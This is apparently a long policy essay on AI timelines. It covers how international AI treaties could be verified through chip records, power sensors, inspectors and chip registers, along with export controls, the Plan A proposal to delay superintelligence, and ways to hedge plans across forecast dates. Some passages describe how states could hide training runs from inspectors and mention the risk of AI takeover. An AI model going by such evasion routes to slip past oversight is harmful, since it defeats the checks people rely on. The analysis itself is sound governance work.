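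The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that inspections can miss hidden sites. Iraq accepted inspections under the treaty but still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments did not agree on broader powers to look for undeclared sites until 1997.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for inspecting companies. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, which, like AI developers, have trade secrets to protect. But by the 1990s most armies had little use for chemical weapons, whereas every major power considers AI useful.

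The Montreal Protocol was agreed fastest, with formal negotiations taking only the final nine months. A few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and could sell substitutes, and no country gained a military advantage by cheating. Its members can also tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and an AI agreement would need something similar. However, compliance with the Protocol is easier to check than compliance with an AI agreement would be. Countries report their own production, and in 2018 scientists detected illegal emissions by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret training run.

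Preparation can greatly shorten the last stage. The US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspectors were at work the following July. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with making that treaty politically possible. A crisis can speed up the earlier stages too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which both led to fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between enemies.

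### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose that two countries agree not to train any model above a certain size until outside experts have tested it for dangerous abilities. Each country declares its large data centres and what it ran on them. On Baker and colleagues' framework, inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- The declared work followed the rules.
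- Nobody used the same chips for other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere.

A cheat will go for whichever check is weakest, so three good checks and one bad one make a bad treaty.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry out these checks. The chips could keep signed records of their work. Separate devices could tap the data passing between chips, or compare the chips' power use with what the declared work should need. The other three methods are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects could escape them.

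Records kept by the chips would be the most precise, but chip security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified security module from Intel. If inspectors found a flaw like that in the hardware after a treaty came into force, they might be unable to repair it, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and power sensors avoid some of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips, but inspectors would have to infer from outside what a chip is doing, and somebody could hide work within the margin of error.

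Much of this technology was still at an early stage in 2026. The *Fingerprinting* paper proposes a schematic design for a network tap. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), secure records of what AI chips have run still need research before a treaty body could depend on them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current flowing into Nvidia chips, some of which contain training runs hidden inside ordinary use. This is the right kind of test because a government that wanted to cheat would try to hide training runs in the same way.

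### How many years the tools need

Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the devices, then having world-class attackers try to break them, and only then manufacturing them in bulk. Whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate lead times for several other mechanisms, shown in the middle three rows of the table. The last row shows Harack and colleagues' estimate.

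| Tool | Lead time | Ready if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, physical inspections | Little | 2027 |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 |
| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | After 2029 |
| New chips with stronger security, in general use | 2–5 years | 2029–2032 |
| Robust checks on the rules for AI in data centres | 5 years of serious effort | 2032 |

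The engineering would therefore take less time than most of the treaties in the first table did. Governments that expect full automation in 2045 could build the tools before negotiating, but if they expect it in 2030, they would have to rely mostly on inspectors and informants. Harack and colleagues expect that some rules still couldn't be verified after five years, especially the detailed limits on AI in weapons, because armies won't let rivals examine their weapons closely enough.

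Five years of serious effort could also take more than five calendar years. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific research problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders had given $4.1 million to one family of devices in 2024 and had announced $2–10 million more for related hardware. At that level of spending, most of the five years' work could still remain in 2032.

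Commercial technology is helping with verification. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran agreed code on private data without showing the data to each other. He thinks companies and regulators could use the method at scale now. But its makers designed it for business customers, and he wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the US or China to break in. A system that could protect state secrets will take a few more years.

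### How the hold on chips weakens

AI treaties look feasible partly because few factories can make the most advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of them. But controlling chips becomes steadily less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability.

Suppose that in 2027 somebody could train a dangerous model in three months with 100,000 chips, and that inspectors can find any group of 1,000 chips or more. The table shows how many chips of the same type it would take in later years to train such a model in the same time, if the computation needed falls by half or by two-thirds each year.

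| Years later | Halves each year | Falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 410 |
| 10 | 98 | 2 |

If the compute needed for a dangerous run halves every year, a limit set in 2027 is about a thousand times too high after ten years (2^10 = 1,024), and inspectors can no longer detect the run after six and a half. Scher and Thiergart use the faster rate in the table, which is closer to recent experience and roughly matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models. At that rate, the limit is about 59,000 times too high after ten years, and inspectors can no longer detect the run after a little over four.

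With computation also getting cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $1,200 ten years later. The 2024 estimate predates METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled, raising efficiency ninefold a year, inspectors would have about two years.

These rates probably won't last for a decade if full automation takes until the 2040s, because slow algorithmic progress is one of the most likely reasons for such a delay. If efficiency rose by only 50% a year, the limit would be 58 times too high after ten years, and inspectors could find the run for more than eleven years. So if AI arrives late, control over chips will probably weaken more slowly too.

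Baker and colleagues don't think any treaty can keep a given AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use inspections to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can use the time before each new ability spreads (the "adaptation buffer") to prepare. This approach could still work in 2045, since whoever has the most chips will usually have the most capable AI. But it would do less to prevent an AI takeover, which a single developer could cause.

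Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit training runs, track chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would give governments more time, but a small group of researchers is much harder to detect than a data centre.

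Automation may also weaken whistleblowing, the readiest tool for detecting violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Any of them might have reported a violation. If AI systems do most of the research by 2035, a secret project could involve far fewer people who might report it.

One part of the work, accounting for AI chips, gets easier with time if it starts early. The hardest chips to find are those that factories shipped before anyone kept records. Suppose that inspectors record every new chip from 2029, and that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every two years. By 2045, the unrecorded chips would provide less than half a percent of the total, even if they all still worked. If inspectors start in 2043 instead, the unrecorded share in 2045 could be as high as half. So a government with a multi-decade timeline can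 settle the wording of a treaty later, but it should start the chip register now.

China's growing chip industry weakens any plan that relies on the US and its allies refusing to supply chips. It would do much less damage to an agreement that China had joined, because China would be opening its factories to inspectors. Advanced factories in countries that hadn't signed would be a bigger problem for such an agreement.

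### Export controls

The US already restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and the value of these export controls depends heavily on when AI arrives. Scher and Thiergart note that a secure American lead could make a treaty unnecessary for a while, since the US could control the most advanced AI through its own laws. The controls also keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement. But the controls may push China to build up its own chip supply faster, though the two researchers can't say by how much.

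Whether the controls help the US or China can depend on when AI arrives. Suppose, as an invented example, that they immediately halve China's computing power but make it grow 5% faster each year than it otherwise would. After about fourteen years (1.05^14 ≈ 2), China has as much computing power as it would have had without the controls, and from then on it has more. The controls therefore help the US if AI arrives in 2030 and help China if it arrives in 2045. If the growth advantage is 10%, China catches up in about seven years.

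The evidence for late 2026 fits both parts of the example. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At around 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, that would be about a million chips of the H100 generation. Chips are clearly getting past the controls, but smuggled chips are expensive and come without proper support, so the demand for them suggests that Chinese chips weren't yet a good enough substitute.

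Evidence that U.S. export controls strengthen China's chip industry is easier to find in investment commentary than in careful studies. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a market that subsidies never could. That is plausible, since a chipmaker improves by selling to demanding customers. However, China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them.

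The United States is tightening its rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule aimed at overseas access took effect on 19 November. Bills are also before Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

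Someone who expects AI in the 2040s has less reason to support tighter export controls as a way to preserve a lead, but they might still want better enforcement to prepare for an international agreement. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export checks to test methods that a wider agreement could adopt later. Treaty inspectors will need to know how smugglers disguise chip shipments, for example, and officials enforcing export controls could start learning this in 2028.

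A large American lead may also both help and hinder negotiations, because the country that is behind has good reason to accept a freeze, while the one ahead has more to lose from it. The US and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. If the US and China are equally strong in AI by 2045, as Taylor and MacAskill expect, neither could hope to win easily, and both might prefer a deal.

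### A delay that governments choose

So far the delay has come from technical difficulty. Governments could also delay superintelligence, and a world without it in 2040 because of a treaty would differ greatly from one where nobody knew how to build it.

The most detailed proposal for a chosen delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which the group published in July 2026. Its authors present it as a recommendation and don't predict that it will happen. In their scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and American and Chinese action delays it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of the plan, summarises the steps:

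1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances, the US proposes joint regulation and China accepts.
2. The two countries take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the power use of large sites. They expect to find 98.5%.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together.
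5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they trust the results, they give aligned AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The plan delays superintelligence much more than it delays automation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, in the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone planning for schools or pensions should treat the scenario as a short timeline.

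The paper argues against a pause lasting much beyond a decade, because agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran had operated for little more than two years when the US left it. The treaties limiting American and Russian long-range missiles lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier every year, and the world would remain exposed to dangers that aligned AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

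The missing 1.5% of chips sets another limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. As a rough check, the project would need algorithms 67 times as efficient as today's to match what all the chips can do now. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take under four years. It would take ten years if efficiency grew only about 1.5-fold a year. A small team with few chips for experiments might well be that slow, but not if it could copy the licensed projects' discoveries.

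Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, while Harack and colleagues assume robust checks would take five years of serious effort. The estimates may differ partly because Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions and want a system that can protect state secrets. If five years is closer to correct, Plan A would depend on inspectors in data centres for its first years.

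The plan's politics have drawn more criticism than its engineering. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan assumes American leaders will, by 2028, have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and of the race with China. The same reader thought a government with those views would be frightened enough to take over the AI companies, a possibility the plan leaves out. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that such a strange plan would persuade policymakers.

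For people with multi-decade timelines, a more important objection is that the plan may solve a problem that doesn't exist. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more on what happens if AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows. Alexander accepts that his whole argument fails if AI is on course to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s. The harm from being wrong would depend on how governments set the ceiling. If AI stayed well below it, the ceiling would restrict nobody, and the world would have paid for some inspections and a chip register. If officials set it too low and refused to raise it, people would lose medicines and other benefits for nothing.

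How quickly governments need an agreement depends on why AI is late. If AI is late because it is hard to build, a treaty that takes until 2040 may still be in time, and someone who hides a few thousand chips can do little harm because nobody knows how to build anything very dangerous with them. But without an emergency, politicians may not bother to negotiate. If AI is late because governments are holding it back, the agreement has to work within a few years and then keep working, since its collapse could bring superintelligence soon afterwards. People whose 2040 forecasts assume a deal like Plan A therefore have a reason to pursue that deal quickly.

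### Where the talks stand

The US and China have begun to talk, though not about inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By 19 November, the day the new export rule took effect, President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

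Separately, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules or send inspectors, and the panel's remit excludes military uses. They resemble the scientific work that preceded the ozone treaty more than the treaty itself.

An incident channel is useful, but inspections can take decades to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in 1963, and their inspectors first visited each other's missile sites 25 years later, in 1988. Another 25 years from 2026 would end in 2051, after the median date that even the LEAP panel's experts give for AGI if it arrives this century.

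*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* quotes an open letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said he would prefer a slower timeline but that a slowdown is very hard to enforce when rival countries are building the same technology. Better verification would make a slowdown easier to enforce, though it wouldn't remove the rivalry.

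The dialogue could start on this before either government agrees to any limits. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to prepare verification measures for rapid growth in AI capability. There is a precedent from the Cold War. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they left it unratified because they couldn't agree on how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a blast at its test site with their own instruments, and they ratified the treaty in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar joint test, using a power sensor to take measurements on a few racks of chips.

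## How can plans hedge when forecasters disagree by fifteen years or more?

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planners should adopt a wide probability distribution over AI timelines, whatever its median, instead of trying to settle whether timelines are short or long. Informed people still disagree after years of watching the same evidence, so anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to believe that equally informed colleagues are almost certainly wrong.

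Many forecasters already give a wide range of dates. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that such AI could come next year or six presidential terms from now, which he thinks is a much better summary than "four years".

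A wide distribution of possible dates doesn't justify planning around whichever one is most convenient. Ord compares a minister who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. The mayor hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year but carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet. Waiting for certainty is no better, because only the crudest responses will still be possible by then.

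His argument is weaker if the forecasters aren't independent, and many of them aren't. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts, Eli Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Three years earlier he had adjusted in the opposite direction, because he thought people who go into AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. Five forecasters who talk to each other every week may hold closer to one opinion than five, so a planner should give weight to separate lines of reasoning instead of counting forecasters.

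### Whether some forecasters deserve more weight

A planner could also give more weight to forecasters with better records. The standard method is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. For example, if two equally weighted forecasters gave an event probabilities of 20% and 5%, and it happened, their new weights would be 80% and 20%.

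Forecasters' track records so far don't show which side is more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people. Those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. The group predicted most benchmark results well. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But it expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion.

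This was a weak test of multi-decade timelines. Half the participants expected full automation by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so very few had a median in the late 2040s. Benchmarks are also the wrong thing to test, because a forecaster can predict every 2025 score correctly and still be wrong by twenty years about full automation. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines because they think high scores mean less, and cites this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland.

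Newer evidence deserves weight because the older forecasts were made without it. The LEAP panel gave its dates in spring 2026, before METR estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled. Some panelists might now choose earlier dates, though those who already expected AI to speed up AI research have less reason to.

### Mixing forecasts without averaging dates

Once a planner has chosen weights, the simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities they give for the same date:

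chance by a given date = the sum, over all forecasters, of weight × that forecaster's chance by that date.

The table gives equal weight to Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast and the LEAP panel's. Their milestone definitions differ slightly, so the results are approximate.

| Forecast | By January 2033 | By January 2037 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 63% | 76% | End of 2030 |
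| LEAP's median expert | Less than 20% | About 20% | Around 2057 |
| Equal mixture | 31–41% | About 48% | Around 2038 |

Averaging the two median dates would give about 2044, six years later than the mixture's median. More importantly, a single date leaves out the roughly one-in-three chance that AI arrives by 2033. Even someone who gives Kokotajlo's forecast only a fifth of the weight should put at least 12% on an arrival before 2033.

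Averaging medians is one case of averaging quantiles, which means averaging the dates by which each forecaster gives a 10% chance, a 50% chance and so on. The alternative is to average the probabilities that forecasters give for each date. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler show that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, explains that averaging probabilities keeps the extra spread that comes from forecasters disagreeing about the mean. Averaging probabilities can also produce a forecast with two peaks, which fairly represents a field where one group expects AI around 2030 and another around 2050.

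Averaging forecasters' quantiles, which here are dates, gives a narrower combined forecast than averaging their probabilities, and that can be an improvement. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that if each forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, averaging their probabilities produces a forecast that is too wide. But if each forecaster is overconfident, averaging quantiles can leave the combined forecast overconfident too. Lichtendahl and his co-authors tested the methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation, where analysts can learn from hundreds of past errors. Nobody can check whether AI forecasters are calibrated about something that happens once. Averaging dates also doesn't work when some of the probability is on "never", which has no date, and the LEAP panel's median expert gives a 20%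 chance that AGI won't exist by 2100.

Planners make a similar mistake if they estimate the time between two milestones by subtracting their median dates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives median dates about three and a half years apart for two milestones. At the first, an AI company would be better off losing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. At the second, AI beats top experts at nearly everything. But if the first comes before 2035, he expects the second to follow in about a year and three quarters. The gaps differ because each step has a small chance of taking very long, which pushes the later median out, and because reaching the first milestone early is a sign that the next will come quickly. A planner who sees the first milestone arrive could have half as much time left as subtracting the medians would give.

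### Dividing a budget between dates

A mixed forecast still leaves the question of how much to spend on each date. Suppose that returns diminish logarithmically, so that every doubling of the money spent on a date adds the same amount of good. If a date has probability p and leverage L (the good that effort does if AI arrives then), and a funder spends x on it, the funder wants to maximise

the sum, over all dates, of p × L × ln(x),

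with the amounts adding up to the budget. One more dollar on a date is worth p × L ÷ x. If that figure were higher for one date than for another, the funder could do more good by moving a dollar across, so in the best plan it is the same for every date. That happens only when x is proportional to p × L.

The probabilities and leverages in this example are invented.

| AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of budget |
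|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 2 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Middle | 30% | 1.3 | 0.39 | 26% |
| Late | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 20% |

Without diminishing returns, each dollar would be worth 0.80 if spent on the early date and less than half that if spent elsewhere, so the whole budget would go to the early date. If returns diminish, but more slowly than logarithmically, the best split lies between that and the logarithmic one. For example, if achievement rises with the 0.3 power of money, as research does in Cook and Corlouer's model, the early date gets about 62% of the budget and the other two get about 22% and 15%.

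A funder can work with rough guesses about probability and leverage, but should be wary of leaving any plausible date almost unfunded. If the three dates deserved equal weight, the 54–26–20 split would do as much good as a perfect split of a budget 9% smaller, while a 90–5–5 split would do as much as a perfect split of a budget 61% smaller. Even if the weights in the table are right, a 90–5–5 split wastes the equivalent of 35% of the money. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* similarly recommends putting some planning into futures where AI goes slowly, and making "Kelly-bets". The Kelly rule, which tells gamblers how much to stake so that their money grows fastest in the long run, comes from maximising the same logarithm.

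These shares are for the whole field, so each funder has to account for what others spend. Suppose others already spend $90 million, with 80% on the early date and 10% on each of the other two. A new funder with $10 million should give nothing to the early date, about $7 million to the middle one and $3 million to the late one, even though more than half of all spending should go to the early date.

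Nobody seems to know how the field divides its effort between early and late timelines, and Delaney suggests that somebody should find out. Ord's impression is that people who specialise in AI risk already favour early dates heavily, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on them, but he says the full range of work is hard to see. He thinks governments, universities and the rest of civil society do far too little about an early arrival. If he is right, a ministry should spend its next million on preparing for an early arrival, while a specialist charity with the same forecast should spend its next million on work suited to a later one.

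### Why people should specialise

Spreading effort across timelines makes sense for a field, because the hundredth person doing a job usually adds less than the tenth. Individual researchers have more reason to specialize, since they are normally much more useful in their fifth year on a subject than in their first. A researcher who splits each week equally between preparations for three different forecast dates may never become good at any of them.

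This supports Delaney's advice that people should specialise even when they share a forecast. Work on US government policy is useful on almost any timeline. Policy in China, or in middle powers such as Britain and Canada, matters more if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because those countries need time to gain influence over it.

A funder or government can't specialise in this way without leaving a gap. A charity that covers only late arrival is useful if others cover early arrival, but a government is responsible for its citizens whenever AI comes. One reader of Delaney's essay proposed a grid with types of work as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Funders could use it to spot empty columns and find projects that score well in several. Those projects are worth more than they first appear under the allocation rule, because the same dollar counts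 towards more than one date.

### Spreading effort too thin

The main objection to hedging is that the field may be too small for it. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* agrees that effective altruists expect AGI too soon, but wishes their movement were big enough to hedge more.

The logarithm doesn't capture this problem because it makes the first dollar spent on a date the most valuable, whereas many projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. Suppose a funder has $100 million and useful work on any date needs at least $60 million. The 54–26–20 split would then fail at all three dates, and the funder should put everything into the early one.

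This is a good reason for a team of ten not to hedge, but a weaker one for a field of roughly 1,400 people, since a fifth of them would still be about 280. Experienced managers are scarce, though, and a few tasks might need nearly all of them at once. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If a government adopted this proposal, within weeks it would need most of the people who understand verification. Organisations planning for later timelines could agree in advance to lend their staff for six months in such a case, and they would lose little if they were never asked.

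### Testing plans against many futures

Planners can also start from the plans instead of the forecasts. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual approach of predicting first, then choosing the best action for that forecast. That approach often ends in gridlock over the forecast, or in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

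RAND's analysts run a computer model of an existing plan under hundreds of different assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address it, and test it again. One client, a water agency in southern California, had a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost target in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Most of the failures occurred when three things happened together: less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a bigger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

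Keeping the same first steps, but checking supply against demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large, cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency could instead have built more of everything at the start, but it chose this adaptive approach with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 cases. The adaptive approach also won over some local people who doubted that the climate was changing, because they could see the point of checking without accepting a climate forecast.

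The same approach can narrow arguments about AI timelines. Planners can ask what they would have to believe to prefer one project over another, rather than when AI will arrive. A ten-year project that does twice as much good as an immediate one would be the better choice under both the LEAP panel's figures and Ord's, even though their medians are almost twenty years apart, but not under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. The only remaining disagreement is over the project's survival probability.

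The method is harder to apply to AI than to water for two reasons. First, RAND had a working model of the region's water supply, and nobody has a comparable model of how a law or a research programme changes the risk of AI takeover. Second, a result such as 30 failures in 200 futures is reassuring only if the 200 are a fair sample, so the method still relies on some judgement about probability. The method is best used to find a plan's weak points. For example, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers fails if AI arrives before they graduate, if their methods go out of date or if its donors' shares crash. Its managers could prepare for all three without agreeing on which is most likely, by having the fellows do useful research in the first year, revising the course every year and keeping a financial reserve.

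### Signposts and what they should trigger

An adaptive plan needs signposts, events that people agree on in advance as reasons to change course. Mengesha (2026) proposes a public registry for them in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vagueness helps them in negotiations.

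The AI Futures Project shows how to turn a forecast into a signpost. In its August 2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast. He expected the gain over working without AI to double every five months, and AI to be able to replace the programmers once it made them about twenty times as fast. That implies they would be about 3 times as fast by mid-January 2027, 5 times by mid-June and 9 times by mid-November, and would reach the threshold in late May 2028. If programmers are still twice as fast in June 2027, something in that forecast is wrong.

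People using a signpost have to decide beforehand how to measure it. Anthropic's staff had put the speed-up at 4 in April, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 2 to correct for their optimism. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* when they compared real progress with their scenario. They settled on about 65% of the predicted pace, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They later revised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in.

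The table suggests some signposts for a field that wants to cover both 2030 and 2045. The thresholds are judgement calls.

| Signpost | What to do |
|---|---|
| Outside researchers find AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more at a second leading company, as Lifland and colleagues infer it does at Anthropic | Move flexible staff and money to work that pays off within two years, and press governments to slow development |
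| A leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than return to the AI of 2020 | Assume there may be less than two years left, stop starting projects that need longer, and carry out any emergency plans |
| AI matches experienced researchers at judging work that is hard to check | Move 2040s forecasts earlier, and hand more safety research to AI |
| Programmers at AI companies are still no more than three times as fast in mid-2027 | Convert some short grants into five-year ones |
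| The leading AI companies' combined revenue grows by less than half in a year | Start long projects that are on hold, and rely less on donors who hold AI shares |

The third row would matter most to people with multi-decade timelines. Greenblatt thinks AI's taste and judgement are improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, and slow progress there is one of the better remaining reasons to expect full automation in the 2040s.

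Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will arrive within three years, and a signpost that appears 80% of the time if it will and 20% of the time if it won't. Seeing the signpost raises the chance to only 50% (0.16 ÷ 0.32). At those odds, it is sensible to lend staff for six months but not to close every long-term programme.

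### Why plans should be cheap to reverse

Forecasts can also reverse direction faster than an organisation can. The table uses the AI Futures Project's records of when two of its forecasters expected AI to match top experts at virtually everything.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
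| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

By November 2026 both gave a 35–65% chance of it happening before 2028. The group's December 2025 model had forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before then. In April the group shortened its forecasts because AI agents were improving at coding faster than it expected. In November METR's estimate suggested that the speed-up in AI research was much bigger than the December model had allowed.

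In January 2026, the best-known short-timeline forecasters were moving their estimates later. A funder who closed an urgent programme for that reason would have wanted it back by April, because the estimates had moved earlier again. The funder could not have predicted this reversal. As FutureSearch points out, good forecasters shouldn't be able to tell which way they will revise next, because if they could, they should make the change now.

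When forecasts are this unstable, it is worth giving up some performance for flexibility. Suppose a committed plan produces 100 units of value if nothing changes but only 60 if it has to change direction, while a flexible plan produces 90 and 85. The flexible plan is better if the chance of having to change is above about 29%. In practice, flexibility might mean renting computing power instead of buying it, giving grants with an option to extend, or keeping a small core team when a programme shrinks. But some work depends on commitment, which the example leaves out. A researcher on a one-year contract has little reason to spend three years learning a new field. Funders could address this by offering secure jobs in which the assignments can change.

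### The cost of naming a year

Forecasters who name a year risk being dismissed if that year passes without the predicted event. Ord says academics might hope people will treat a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the moment they can start complaining. The scenario *AI 2027* is an example. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The next winter the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians. It added a paragraph to the scenario saying it had never been confident in 2027.

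*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI catastrophe reconsider their focus if 2028 feels much like 2025. A reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 more likely, so a quiet 2028 would hardly count against them. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast supports this objection. It gave a 28% chance of AI matching top experts by January 2029 and a 35% chance of it happening in the four years after that. If AI had not reached that level by January 2029, the chance for the next four years would rise to 49% (35 ÷ 72). A quiet 2027 would count much more against the November forecasts, because it would rule out 35–65% of what the forecasters expected. The only exception would be if governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI down, since the forecasts assume that nobody does.

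Forecasters can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by also predicting intermediate steps. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the prediction had been more precise and had included such steps. If a step doesn't happen when predicted, the forecaster can publicly revise the forecast before its final date.

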